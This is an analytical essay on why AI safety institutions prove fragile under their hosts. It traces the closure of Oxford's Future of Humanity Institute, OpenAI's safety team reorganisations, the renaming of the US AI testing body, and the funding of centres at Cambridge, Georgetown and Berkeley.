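# Why AI safety institutions have proven fragile under university, corporate and political hosts

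## What a host is and what counts as failure

AI safety is the work of finding out how advanced artificial intelligence could do serious harm and making that harm less likely. The oldest organisations in the field date from the early 2000s, and people now do this work at universities, AI companies, government agencies and charities. Many of their institutes and teams belong to a larger body that exists for another purpose. A philosophy faculty housed one of the first research centres, the US Commerce Department houses the government's AI testing body, and the companies that build AI models run their own safety teams.

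Many institutions meant to deal with a long-term risk have had short lives. Oxford closed its Future of Humanity Institute in 2024 after 19 years, a long life by the standards of the field. OpenAI merged its safety and research groups in July 2026 as its head of safety left. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) called this the latest in a long line of safety exits and team disbandments. The American AI testing body opened in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and is now on its third name. One of its directors resigned after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). How much of this their host organizations caused, and whether "short-lived" is the right word, depends on what counts as an ending.

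### What AI safety work is, and why it needs a host

*International AI safety report 2026*, a summary by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, sorts the harms from AI into malicious use (such as help with a cyberattack), malfunction (such as misleading information) and effects on society at large (such as risks to the labour market). It summarises a scientific review that the British government commissioned and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led. According to *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, by the think tank IISD, the review recommends threat modelling (working out in advance how a system could fail or how someone could misuse it), capability evaluations (tests for potentially dangerous abilities) and incident reporting. Other safety researchers study what goes on inside a model, or how to train one to behave as its makers intend, and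 some work on law and policy.

The AI safety field is small. McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimated that it had about 1,100 full-time staff, with about 600 in technical research and 500 in policy and advocacy, up from about 400 in total in 2022. A reader from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley objected that this leaves out everyone who does safety work without the label, and that the centre had about 18 technical staff, not the 10 McAleese had listed. McAleese accepted that the figure covers people at safety organisations and is only a proxy for the size of the field.

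A group that size could work from rented offices, and part of it does. The rest have joined larger bodies because safety work needs things those bodies have, such as standing and the money to pay someone for years to study a question with no customers. Anders Sandberg, a researcher at the Oxford institute from its early years, writes in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024) that academic funders prefer topics with prestige, a track record and a clear home discipline. The institute began with none of these, and its first money came through another part of Oxford, the James Martin 21st Century School.

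Technical work also takes more computing power than most charities can buy. Only people who work for a company or have its permission can test its new models before release. A government agency has more influence than a charity when asking for permission, and a legislature could require companies to grant it, though the American body began with voluntary agreements.

A host is the larger body that employs an institution's staff, holds its money or gives it authority. A funder pays for the work. One body can be both, but often they are separate, and the distinction matters when they want different things.

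### Four things a host controls

A host's most obvious power is over employment. The host decides who joins and who stays, and can wind an institution down without dismissing anybody. Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute typically had two- or three-year contracts. The faculty froze hiring and fundraising in 2020, and in late 2023 it decided not to renew the remaining contracts, according to the institute's closing statement.

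The host may also control money that somebody else gave. In 2018 Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker, awarded the same institute £13.3 million, and the donation behind that grant was then the largest in the faculty's history. The institute had plans for the money, but only the faculty could issue the contracts. Sandberg writes that much of the grant went unspent because the faculty had little administrative capacity for hiring and later stopped hiring altogether.

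Control of the mission covers an institution's purpose, its name and the people it answers to. The American testing body (the US institute, from here on) became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its name no longer includes the word "safety". Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a report by the news site The Information, described a plan to move three of the institute's senior officials into the White House, where they would answer to two of the president's advisers.

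The fourth power is over what an institution may publish and what it may stop. A team can have either right without the other. The US institute stopped publishing its research in 2026, and by August members of Congress were asking why, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). To hold back a model that is otherwise ready for release, a safety team needs either a veto or someone with a veto who will listen to it. OpenAI slowed work on its next model in August 2026, after finding that the model's hacking ability had reached a threshold the company called critical. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) notes that OpenAI has not said who made that decision.

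Hosts hold different combinations of these powers. A university usually employs the staff and holds the grant money but leaves researchers free to publish. An AI company has all four powers and also owns the model under test. A government department can have all four too, but an election may replace the people who exercise them. A donor controls only the money, but if one donor pays for nearly everything, withdrawing that money can close an institution as surely as a faculty's refusal to renew contracts.

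### The kinds of failure

Hosts have used these powers to bring about several different outcomes, all of which newspapers tend to report as a team or institute being "shut down".

| Kind | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | The institution ceases to exist, and its staff leave or lose their posts. | Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute on 16 April 2024. |
| Absorption | The host dissolves the institution and spreads its staff and tasks among other units. | OpenAI reportedly divided the work of its Preparedness team among existing teams in July 2026; TNW also carries the company's denial that it disbanded the team. |
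| Repurposing | The institution continues with a changed mission. | The US institute swapped "safety" for "standards and innovation" in 2025. |
| Loss of independence | The institution continues, but its host gains control over what it may conclude, publish or stop. | Former officials told the Associated Press that the US institute's staff now had to answer informally to a White House office, a change that critics quoted by ABC News fear could mute its findings. |
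| Spin-out | A group leaves its host and sets up as a separate legal body. | The Centre for the Governance of AI left Oxford in 2021. |

The US institute has two rows because one kind of failure can lead to another. The spin-out is a different sort of failure, a breakdown in the relationship with the host. Sandberg says the governance group left to escape the faculty's bureaucratic restrictions and has done very well on its own. The table omits founder dependence, meaning reliance on one person's standing, judgement or relationships, because it is a cause of failure, not a kind of failure. An institution that relies on one person in this way weakens when that person leaves or loses favour, and may then end in any of the ways listed in the table.

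It can be hard to tell whether a reorganisation counts as a failure when it happens. In August 2026 Google was moving its 90-person AI responsibility team out of DeepMind, its AI laboratory, and into its global affairs department. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reports fears that the team would lose access, independence and the ability to detect threats. Whether the team loses its independence depends on how its new managers respond the first time it reaches an unwelcome conclusion.

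### Why "fragile" needs care

Scholars of public administration have also disagreed for decades about what counts as the end of an organization. *Coming to Terms with Termination of Public Organizations* (Kuipers, Yesilkagit and Carroll, 2017) compares twelve studies of why some government bodies survive and others do not. Some of the studies count only outright abolition, while others also count mergers and even name changes, on the ground that each renaming is a political act and shows who is in control. The studies' annual termination rates range from 0.4 to 3.1 per cent, partly because their definitions differ.

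The US institute has died twice since 2023 if a new name counts as an ending, but not at all if only abolition counts. David Lewis, one of the scholars in the review, treats an agency as dead when its name, its function and its distance from the president have all changed. By that test the institute arguably died once, in 2026, if its function really has changed, which is the hardest part to establish from outside. Kuipers and colleagues would drop the language of life and death and record each renaming, merger, transfer or abolition as its own kind of "transition". The table above roughly follows this approach.

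Official records can mislead in either direction. Searing (2020), in *Life, Death, and Zombies*, studied eight small mental-health nonprofits in New York State, four of which looked dead from their tax filings. After interviewing the people who had run those four, Searing still classed one as dead. Another was operating normally. Most members of the third had disbanded and regrouped as a new organisation with a similar purpose, which Searing calls reincarnation. The fourth was a "zombie" that had stopped pursuing its mission but had never formally dissolved. The sample, eight of the twenty organisations Searing approached, is far too small to show how common each fate is, but it does show that an organisation's name and its function can survive separately.

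The Future of Humanity Institute closed, but its closing statement maintained that AI companies, government agencies and universities had taken up the topics it once pursued almost alone. It had reason to say so, but there is some outside support. McAleese put the staff of the Centre for the Governance of AI at 40 in 2025, about as many as the whole Oxford institute had at its peak. The US institute is closer to the opposite case, in which an institution survives but its work stops. It still has its office and $10 million a year but has published no new reports. It is not a zombie in Searing's sense, since it may well be testing models and briefing officials in private, though nobody outside the government can check. Some people quoted by ABC News think that being nearer the president could bring it more prominence and money.

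What counts as failure also depends on the function. Research moves easily, because a researcher who loses a post can take the ideas to the next one. The power to delay a product stays with the host, which must reassign it or let it lapse when the team that held it disappears. The argument over OpenAI's Preparedness team depends on this difference. TNW gives the case for spreading such work across teams, which is that a central risk team can become a place where warnings are filed and forgotten, whereas specialists who sit with the engineers see problems early. Nobody appears to have lost a job, and the August slowdown came after the reported split. The case against is that no single team now sees all the risks, and that the people who would have to stop a product work in the teams that ship it. Both arguments could be right, in which case the change would have helped the research but weakened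 the check on products.

Another distortion is that the press reports closures but not ordinary years, so a history put together from headlines will make the field look more fragile than it is. Of the 70 technical organisations on McAleese's list, 67 were active in 2025, but that figure makes the field look more durable than it is. More than fifty of the 70 date from 2021 or later and have had little time to fail. McAleese found them with an AI search tool and then visited their websites, a method that favours organisations that still have one. The list also treats OpenAI as a single entry, active since 2016, so it doesn't show the teams OpenAI dissolved.

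It isn't always good for an institution to last a long time. Sandberg clearly regrets the end of the Oxford institute, but he still warns that organisations can lose their mission and keep using resources that others would use better. The institute opened as a three-year project and lasted nineteen years.

### The questions to ask of each case

Asking the same questions about each case makes the cases comparable. What did the host control? Were events set off by a change of government, a commercial deadline, a scandal or a slow quarrel over paperwork? Did the host use its power by dismissing people, letting contracts run out, renaming the institution or holding back reports? What survived, counting people, research and authority separately?

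The last question is how the host defends itself, which matters because most of the accounts come from the other side. Sandberg says his history of the Oxford institute is neither unbiased nor complete. The former officials who described the US institute's new reporting line were anonymous. TNW published its article on the Preparedness team without first asking OpenAI for comment, and admitted the next day that it should have. A host's denial needs the same scrutiny. OpenAI said it had not disbanded the team, but in the same statement it said that separate research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to its head of safety. That is close to what the Financial Times described when it broke the story, so the remaining dispute is mostly over whether to call it disbanding.

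## The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, 2005–2024

Oxford has said very little about why it closed the Future of Humanity Institute, so most of the evidence comes from people who worked there. Sandberg finished the institute's own history days before the closure, and Oxford's repository lists it under the Faculty of Philosophy. The fullest outside account is by Ough, a journalist. *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* (Ough, 2024) draws on interviews with former staff, and *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (Ough, 2025) expands the article into a book chapter. The faculty's chair chose not to comment, and the university answered a detailed list of questions with the short statement it had already released. Sandberg and Ough are both fond of the institute, and the people who ran the faculty may remember these years differently.

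### From three-year project to forty staff

In 2005 James Martin, an IT entrepreneur who had begun writing about the future, gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest donation in its history. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher who had come to the Faculty of Philosophy as a postdoctoral fellow, heard that Martin wanted to fund research on the future and made a case to the university's development office. A small part of the gift, enough to pay a few people for three years, went to a new institute with Bostrom as director.

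In its early years, the institute had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. They studied the ethics of human enhancement and, increasingly, existential risks, those that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Money was short, and Sandberg recalls doing less relevant work to pay the bills. The university had a say in appointments from the start, because academics from outside the institute sat on the hiring panels and candidates had to make sense to them.

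Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a 2014 bestseller on the dangers of machines that outthink people, changed the institute's finances. Sandberg gives the main sums:

| Funder | Sum | Years | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| James Martin's school at Oxford | £1.3m | 2006–2012 | Starting and extending the institute |
| The same school's technology programme | £1.2m | 2012–2014 | Research on long-range technological change |
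| Amlin, a reinsurance company | £0.9m | 2013–2016 | Research on risks shared across the insurance industry |
| Private donors | £0.76m | Before 2016 | Donations from a few individuals |
| Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit | $1.8m | 2015 | Grants to the institute's researchers |
| European Research Council | €2m | After 2014 | A project on decisions under deep uncertainty |
| Open Philanthropy | £1.6m | 2017 | Unrestricted support |
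| Open Philanthropy | £13.3m | 2018 | Unrestricted support |

The 2018 grant was larger than all the others combined and came with few conditions, which freed the institute from the kind of work a philosophy faculty would recognise. Niel Bowerman, assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told Ough that the faculty valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while the institute valued ideas that could improve the world. Early on, when the institute was seeking academic grants, it had to produce such papers as well, but by 2018 it had enough money that it no longer needed to.

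It used the money to hire. In 2018 it launched a Research Scholars Programme, which gave young researchers two years at the institute, and a scholarship for doctoral students from across the university. A team on AI governance, begun in 2017, became the institute's largest. Just before the pandemic the institute had about 40 staff, and Sandberg remembers desks in every space and standing room only at research meetings. Ough writes that it was by then larger than the faculty that housed it, but gives no headcount for the faculty, so it is hard to know how literally to take this. The institute did employ far more non-philosophers than philosophers. The philosophy faculty was now responsible for biologists, computer scientists and policy researchers whose work its members had little reason to follow.

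Several staff told Ough that relations got worse after a new faculty chair arrived in 2018. In 2019 the staff brainstormed threats to the institute itself, writing their ideas in a shared document and voting on them. One participant told Ough that many people had suggested some version of "administrative headwinds" and that some had specifically named a hiring freeze. Critics were therefore unfair when they later joked that the institute had foreseen every catastrophe except its own. Another suggestion at the session, which got ten votes, was that too much of the institute's work would sit in private documents and have no effect, and the participant thought this had happened to the brainstorm itself.

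### How a faculty can close an institute that has money

The institute was not a separate legal entity. Its researchers were university employees and its grants went into a faculty account, so it needed its host's consent for every hire, grant and contract extension. A host that refuses hires and contract extensions can eventually leave an institute with no staff, however rich its donors are.

Grants were slow to arrive even after the funder and the university had approved them. One of the institute's administrators counted 308 emails to get a small approved grant paid into the institute's account. Staff jokingly adopted this as a unit of work, "the Oxford". Sandberg doesn't say how long the payment took or who wrote most of the emails, and a single count doesn't show what was normal. But a faculty that needs 308 emails for a small grant would struggle with one of £13.3 million, and much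 of that money did go unspent.

A more serious example came during the pandemic, when Jan Kulveit, a researcher at the institute, led a project that forecast the spread of COVID-19. It advised officials from several governments and, according to Sandberg, reached 10,000 users a day. Kulveit wanted to extend it to medium-range forecasts for the whole world, which could have warned of a second wave, and a philanthropic funder offered to pay. The university could not readily take the money, partly because the project would have used it to hire outside software engineers, and the expansion never happened. Kulveit told Ough that universities process grants too slowly for a crisis, and worried that the same would be true of other risks the institute studied. The rules on contractors and grants presumably suited most of a philosophy faculty's work but were useless in an emergency, so they could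 hold the project back even if nobody was hostile to it.

Hiring was harder still. The institute had to fit new staff into Oxford's pay scales and found it nearly impossible to appoint a senior researcher from outside philosophy. A former member told Ough that the institute had lost one recruit because the faculty moved too slowly.

A freeze on the Future of Humanity Institute's hiring and fundraising began in 2020. The institute's closing statement and Sandberg both blame the faculty, though Ough writes at one point that the university imposed it. The fundraising freeze probably did less harm, given how much money the institute already had. The hiring freeze was devastating because the institute employed people on short contracts. An institute with 40 people on contracts of two or three years must renew or replace between 13 and 20 of them every year to stay the same size, so under a freeze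 it shrinks without anyone being dismissed. The faculty occasionally lifted the freeze after negotiation, but never for long enough to reverse the losses.

Tanya Singh, who held several senior operations posts, sometimes worked 22-hour days to keep the institute running. By the time she left in June 2022, headcount had returned to its level in 2017, the year she joined. The faculty replaced her with a part-time administrator on loan, who covered a fraction of her hours. Sandberg mentions in an appendix that the institute also lost the ability to update its own website in 2022.

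In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts. In March 2024 a university IT worker interrupted Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher at the institute, at his desk and first told him that it was closing and that he would have to return his computer. The institute closed on 16 April.

### Why the faculty did it

Every former staff member Ough interviewed believed that the freeze and the measures around it were meant to throttle the institute. Bostrom described new rules and procedures that seemed designed to slow everything down. An academic from another department had the impression that the philosophers didn't think much of the institute. These accounts don't establish a motive, since the philosophers could have held the institute in low regard without planning to close it. The faculty also housed the Global Priorities Institute, a more conventionally academic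 centre that was still open when Ough wrote, so it had no blanket objection to research on the far future.

The reason the university gave Bostrom was that it did not have the "operational bandwidth" to manage the institute. Sandberg, on the other side of the quarrel, partly blames the same shortage for the unspent grant money. Both sides agree that the faculty's office was too small for the job, but they disagree about whether it had to be. Grants of that size could have paid for more administrators if the faculty had been willing to employ them. Within four months of the closure, Oxford announced a Human-Centered AI Lab in the same faculty, with new staff and a promise of "big-picture thinking". Ough considers the lab a replacement. A new lab may need little administration, but the old institute was also small by 2024, so a shortage of administrators explains its closure less well than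 it might explain a freeze in 2020.

The institute had also given the faculty many reasons to be tired of it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former senior administrator, later wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". The individual offences were small. Staff used Gmail instead of the university's email and travelled without filing risk assessments. Once they bought a SIM card for a visitor and forgot to cancel it, so the faculty had to pay the monthly charges. Ough connects this impatience with administration to Bostrom's argument that the future could contain so much happiness that any delay in reaching it is an enormous loss. People who believe this will find it hard to be patient with paperwork, and administrators will notice their impatience.

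Sandberg concedes much of this in the final report, under the heading "Where we failed". He writes that the institute did not put enough effort into university politics to form a stable relationship with its faculty. Several times, it made serious mistakes in messages to other parts of the university because it misjudged how people there would take them. He adds that the institute kept its informal habits too long as it grew. His admission is stronger evidence than the complaints because it goes against his own interest.

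Much of the neglect traces back to Bostrom. He wanted to shield his researchers and himself from the distractions of academic life. He worked at night, and Singh estimated that she knocked on his door seven or eight times in five years. According to all the accounts Ough collected, he spent little time on relations with the faculty. In August 2021 Owen Cotton-Barratt, the mathematician who had set up the Research Scholars Programme, resigned. In a gently worded letter, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but criticised his management. He wrote that Bostrom delegated badly, put little effort into communicating with staff, and had harmed the institute by putting his own research ahead of its relationship with the university. Cotton-Barratt shared the letter with colleagues and some of the institute's allies, and somebody else passed it to the faculty. Bostrom told Ough that the letter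 was well meant but set the institute back about a year in its dealings with the administration.

Carla Cremer, a former research scholar, was harsher, telling Ough that Bostrom was autocratic and ignored signs of trouble. She said stubbornness might be a good quality in a philosopher, but not in the head of an institute with difficult politics to manage. The institute was a fairly pure case of founder dependence. Bostrom won over the first donor with his argument, attracted later ones with his book, and used his judgement of people to staff the institute. That success made it big enough to be a problem for Oxford, and Bostrom, the only person with the standing to repair the relationship, wasn't interested in that work.

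The institute asked Open Philanthropy, its main donor, to tell the vice-chancellor, the head of the university, that the institute should have more autonomy. Staff told Ough that this was badly received. A faculty would understandably resent a donor going over its head, and Open Philanthropy had little to bargain with. It could withhold future gifts, but a faculty that had banned the institute from raising money was unlikely to miss them.

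In January 2023 Bostrom learned that a critic, Émile Torres, was about to publish an email Bostrom had sent to an online mailing list in 1996, when he was 23. In it he had written that black people were less intelligent than white people, as an example of a blunt statement he thought true, and had used a racial slur to describe how most people would hear it. Bostrom published the email himself with an apology that called it disgusting. Some of his staff disapproved of the apology, and one alumnus called it insensitive. The university suspended him and opened an investigation.

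While he was suspended, Bostrom could not contact his colleagues or work for the institute. The staff asked the university what would happen to them. Ough reports that it refused to discuss this with them, saying it was a matter for the director, whom it had suspended. In August the university told Bostrom that it did not consider him a racist and that it thought his apology was sincere, and he returned to work. A few months later the faculty decided not to renew the contracts. Bostrom asked whether the email had played any part in the closure. He says the university told him it had not, and Oxford has not contradicted him.

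The freeze dates from 2020, before three events that may each have made it harder to lift but cannot have caused it. Cotton-Barratt's letter reached the faculty in 2021 at the earliest; FTX, the cryptocurrency firm whose founder had courted the institute's circle, collapsed in late 2022; and the email became public in 2023. The remaining causes are the institute's rapid growth, its bad relations with the faculty, and possibly the change of chair in 2018. Most likely, the institute outgrew a small administration and had used up the goodwill that might have persuaded the faculty to expand it. The hostility its staff describe could be real and still have begun as exasperation. Why the faculty went from freezing the institute to closing it is much less clear, and the university's assurance about the email is the only direct evidence on that point.

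Oxford's public statement, which the Oxford Times printed in full, gives no detailed reasons for closing the institute. In three sentences, the university said that it regularly considers the best structures for its research, that after such consideration "the decision was made to close" the institute, and that it recognises the institute's contribution to an emerging field, which researchers elsewhere at Oxford are likely to continue. The statement doesn't repeat the point about operational bandwidth that Bostrom heard in private. The newspaper also carried his account, from a statement to The Guardian, in which he described a growing pressure to conform and then "death by bureaucracy".

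### The rescues that failed

The senior staff spent years looking for a solution. They considered appointing a chief executive to manage the institute while Bostrom directed its research. This would have addressed Cotton-Barratt's criticisms, and might have worked well in 2017, but it would have left the faculty in control of hiring. They also discussed joining one of Oxford's self-governing colleges and held talks about moving to the physics faculty. Either move would have given the institute a new host while keeping the Oxford name. Some staff suspected the Faculty of Philosophy of sabotaging the physics plan, though Ough reports this only as a suspicion.

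They could also have left the university, as the AI governance team did in 2021. According to Ough, they stayed because they valued the association with Oxford. An institute that studied the end of the world and the uploading of minds had needed a respected university's name to be taken seriously, at least at first, and its researchers had gone on to address members of the British parliament and a United Nations committee. In a 2018 poem, Bostrom praised the university's inefficiency for leaving "spaces and hiding places" where odd projects could grow, though the institute was harder to hide once it had grown from four people to forty.

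Bostrom now wishes he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020, the last years when the institute had a large staff to move elsewhere. The staff shrank every year under the freeze, but the occasional exceptions the faculty granted must have made it easier to hope that things would improve. Oxford held the unspent grant, so it isn't clear whether the money could have moved with them. By 2023 the director was suspended and the university would not talk to anyone else, so nobody could negotiate a departure. Bostrom said the closure was a relief, because he had expected the faculty to let the institute shrink until nothing was left.

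Most of the people carried on with similar work. Toby Ord, the philosopher who wrote *The Precipice*, a popular book on existential risk, and Fin Moorhouse, a former research scholar, joined Forethought, an Oxford nonprofit with no tie to the university. Sandberg joined an independent research centre in Stockholm. Ough counts dozens of alumni at AI companies, think tanks and government agencies. They no longer work together in the same few rooms, which several of them regard as the best thing about the institute. Cremer, however, thought much of the institute's research was of low quality, and possibly harmful to people's understanding of global risk. At a farewell gathering in a pub, Ord called the institute's closure overdetermined.

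### The lessons in the final report

Sandberg closes by advising anyone who wants to build a similar institute to value long-term funding with few restrictions over large sums. The 2018 grant partly supports this, since much of it was never spent. He also recommends hiring curious administrators who understand the purpose of the work, finding friendly people within the host who can explain each side to the other, and adding structure as the organisation grows, before the lack of it does damage. He still thinks researchers need protection from university bureaucracy, but adds in brackets that they should not ignore institutional politics. This is sound advice, but its two parts are in tension, because somebody has to deal with the bureaucracy. At Oxford, that work fell to a director who preferred not to be disturbed and a handful of exhausted operations staff who had no authority over the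 faculty.

Sandberg's advice on contracts is more doubtful. He recommends short renewable ones because it is practically impossible to dismiss anyone at Oxford and the institute wanted to take chances on unusual people. It offered extensions to perhaps 30 per cent of those it hired. This worked while the institute decided whom to keep, but once the faculty took over that decision, the faculty could empty the institute by letting contracts expire. Permanent staff would have been hard to remove and would have had a much stronger negotiating position. Permanent posts would also have made the institute slower and more cautious in its hiring, and perhaps a duller place to work. But a successor that copies the short contracts needs the right to renew them itself, which it probably won't have inside a university.

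## Other university centres at Oxford, Cambridge, Berkeley and Georgetown

When the Future of Humanity Institute closed in April 2024, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy still housed the Global Priorities Institute, which studied some of the same questions in a more conventional way. The Global Priorities Institute closed fifteen months later, which weakened the previously reasonable conclusion that Bostrom's institute had failed because of bad relations with its host and that a centre with better relations would last. Centres with related aims at Cambridge, Berkeley and Georgetown have so far stayed open, so being hosted by a university doesn't always lead to closure, but it is now harder to say what keeps such a centre open.

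### The Global Priorities Institute

According to its closing page, the Global Priorities Institute opened in 2018 and brought together philosophers, economists and psychologists to study how people can do the most good. It produced the kind of work a faculty expects. Its staff published in *Ethics*, *Noûs* and *The Journal of Philosophy*, and Oxford University Press published four of the institute's five listed books. It held 20 workshops and two series of named lectures. Its training programme for pre-doctoral economists sent 14 alumni to universities such as Berkeley, MIT and Zurich.

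Its work on AI took the same form. Thornley, one of its researchers, wrote in *Philosophical Studies* about the problem of designing AI agents that people can shut down. Another, Thorstad, argued in the same journal against the singularity hypothesis, the idea that AI will improve itself rapidly until it far exceeds human intelligence. With its own staff disputing the field's main assumptions in good journals, the centre resembled an ordinary philosophy department about as closely as any in the field.

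Academics also ran it. The founding director, Hilary Greaves, was an Oxford philosopher. The economist Eva Vivalt succeeded Greaves while on leave from the University of Toronto, and planned to return there in the autumn to teach, as Vivalt wrote in *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*.

Much of the Global Priorities Institute's money came from Open Philanthropy, which was also the Future of Humanity Institute's main donor. After supporting the Global Priorities Institute in August 2022, Open Philanthropy gave it £2,065,000 for running costs and later made two more grants totalling £2,395,000. Part of this money went through the Effective Ventures Foundation, a separate charity, so Oxford did not hold all of it.

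The institute closed at the end of July 2025. Its closing page gives no reason, and neither Oxford nor the institute seems to have published one elsewhere. There is no public evidence that the faculty was to blame, despite what happened to the institute's neighbour, or that the donor was, although the institute needed regular renewals. The closure does show that publishing in respected venues is not enough to keep a centre safe.

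### Cambridge

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which the astronomer Martin Rees co-founded, has spent the past few years trying to become permanent. It is now part of Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity, along with two centres that study AI, and comes under the School of Arts and Humanities. CSER kept its name and its own director, and gained some administrative help. According to a CSER staff list, the centre's coordinator is also the institute's deputy manager, and the institute has a manager as well. The Future of Humanity Institute, by contrast, ended up with a part-time administrator on loan.

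CSER has had more trouble with its director's post. In 2023 a grant, described in the Future of Life Institute's *University of Cambridge*, allowed it to offer the job for five years. Matthew Connelly, a historian, started that July and left about eighteen months later to become a vice dean at Columbia University. The advertisement for his successor, CSER's *Director (Fixed term)* (2024), initially offered only one year, to give the centre time to argue for a permanent post, which depended on the success of a new master's degree. The new director would also have to lead the centre's efforts to "secure longevity" within the university.

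S. M. Amadae, a political scientist from the University of Helsinki, became director in March 2025 and was still in post in 2026. By then CSER had its best protection so far, a professorship of global risk endowed with several million dollars from Carl Feinberg, a software entrepreneur. The university invests the endowment and pays the professor out of the returns, so the post does not end when a grant does. In the University of Cambridge's *An investment in civilisation*, Rees calls the gift "a step towards establishing CSER as a permanent feature of the University", which means he does not think the centre is permanent yet.

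Many of its other posts have end dates. Cambridge advertised two fixed-term assistant professorships to lead a new MPhil in Global Risk and Resilience, with a first intake planned for October 2025. A third, starting by September 2026, had funding for three years "in the first instance", according to the University of Cambridge's *Assistant Professor in Global Risk and Resilience*.

The Grantham Foundation for the Protection of the Environment funds a research post on environmental risks that CSER advertised in June 2026 in *Research Associate (Fixed Term)*. CSER's remit has always allowed such work, but a centre that relies on donors to fund individual posts could survive while its work on AI shrinks.

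### Georgetown and Berkeley

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre in Georgetown's School of Foreign Service, knew years in advance when its grants would run out. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* (2019) records that it opened in 2019 with $55 million over five years. *CSET Receives $42 Million Grant, Set to Self-Fund Through 2025*, in the student newspaper The Hoya, reported that a further $42 million took its total funding above $100 million and was enough to last through 2025. By that time CSET had more than 50 full-time staff. Its director, Dewey Murdick, said the arrangement let researchers pursue the most important topics without being tied to short-term project deliverables.

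Murdick wrote in the 2023 annual report that CSET would diversify its funding in 2024. The replacement grants have been smaller and, in at least one case, much shorter. The Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* (2024) records a grant of $275,000 for twelve months.

In its next available list of annual gifts, CSET (2026) names thirteen donors for 2025, but not Open Philanthropy. The minimum amounts for the donors' gift bands add up to about $2.4 million, whereas the earlier funding averaged more than $14 million a year. The actual total could be far higher because the top band has no upper limit. The centre may also have had money left from earlier grants.

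Helen Toner, who had helped to found the centre, took over from Murdick as interim executive director in September 2025 (CSET, *Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director*, 2025). A strategic review and a new advisory board followed. Georgetown University's *Helen Toner* now lists her as executive director, without "interim". The centre was still recruiting in September 2026, so it has outlived its main grant, though perhaps not at its former size. The job advertised in CSET's *National Security Applications of AI Research Lead* includes helping with funding proposals and meeting possible donors.

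CSET publishes research on AI models and the supply of chips, and some of its newer donors have an interest in those subjects. Google's charitable arm was one of the two largest in 2025, and the chipmaker Nvidia gave a small sum. CSET's *Funding Policy* requires staff to disclose conflicts of interest and limits donors to those who respect the centre's independence. There is no sign that any donor has influenced a report, but CSET has to replace $14 million a year and is less able to refuse money than it was in 2019.

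There is less evidence of strain at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). Stuart Russell, a computer science professor and co-author of a standard textbook on AI, founded it in 2016 with a five-year grant of $5,555,550 from Open Philanthropy (*UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI*, 2016). The grant term ended in 2021, but CHAI was still operating in 2025, when someone at the centre estimated its technical staff at about 18. Russell's professorship doesn't depend on the centre's grants, and AI is already an established subject in computer science departments. The lack of evidence may mean that relations with the university are good, or only that no journalist has interviewed the staff. CHAI is also built around Russell, whom it will have to replace some day, and Cambridge's experience suggests that this can be difficult.

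### What separates the survivors

The five centres differ on most of the points that might explain their fates.

| Centre | Leader | Teaching and output | Fit with the host | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Humanity Institute, closed 2024 | Professor | Books and papers; a scholars' programme | Poor | A very large grant, much of it unspent |
| Global Priorities Institute, closed 2025 | Professors | Many journal papers; training for young economists | Apparently good | Repeated grants for running costs |
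| CSER, open | Professors, recently on fixed terms | Research and a new master's degree | Grouped with two similar centres | Grants for particular posts; one endowed chair |
| CSET, open | Policy researcher | Policy reports; work for student assistants | Close | Over $100 million to 2025, then smaller gifts |
| CHAI, open | Professor | Computer science research | Close | A five-year grant at the start |

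Having a tenured professor in charge does not distinguish the centres that survived from those that closed. Tenure makes it hard for a university to dismiss the person who holds it, but it does not protect other staff. Vivalt had a job in Toronto to return to whatever happened at Oxford, but the junior researchers had no such protection. CSET has lasted seven years, and its present head is not a professor. Seniority might still help in a quarrel, since a professor who belongs to the department can argue with colleagues as an equal, though Bostrom had that standing and rarely used it.

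Peer-reviewed output doesn't explain any better which centres survived. The Global Priorities Institute had a long list of journal papers and closed, while CSET mostly writes reports for policymakers and is still open. The evidence that teaching helps a centre survive is somewhat stronger, because Cambridge explicitly tied the future of the director's post to a degree course. Students often bring in fees and give a university a practical reason to keep a centre's staff. But the degree is too new to have kept a centre open, and neither CSET nor CHAI seems to have needed one to survive.

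Fit with the home department looks like a more promising explanation. Joel Hellman, the dean of Georgetown's foreign service school, told The Hoya that CSET was doing exactly what the school thinks is critical for the future. By then, more than 70 of the school's students had worked on the centre's reports. Nobody has quoted an Oxford philosopher saying anything similar about the Future of Humanity Institute. The Global Priorities Institute does not fit the pattern, though it did bring economists and psychologists into a philosophy faculty, a milder mismatch than the Future of Humanity Institute's. It is unknown whether this caused any friction.

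Long grants help a centre get started. CSET and CHAI each had five years to hire people and prove their worth before they needed a renewal. But a long grant can't make up for a host that won't hire, and the Future of Humanity Institute closed with money it had been unable to spend. A centre can also survive on short grants if new ones follow, as CSER has done with posts funded for three years or less.

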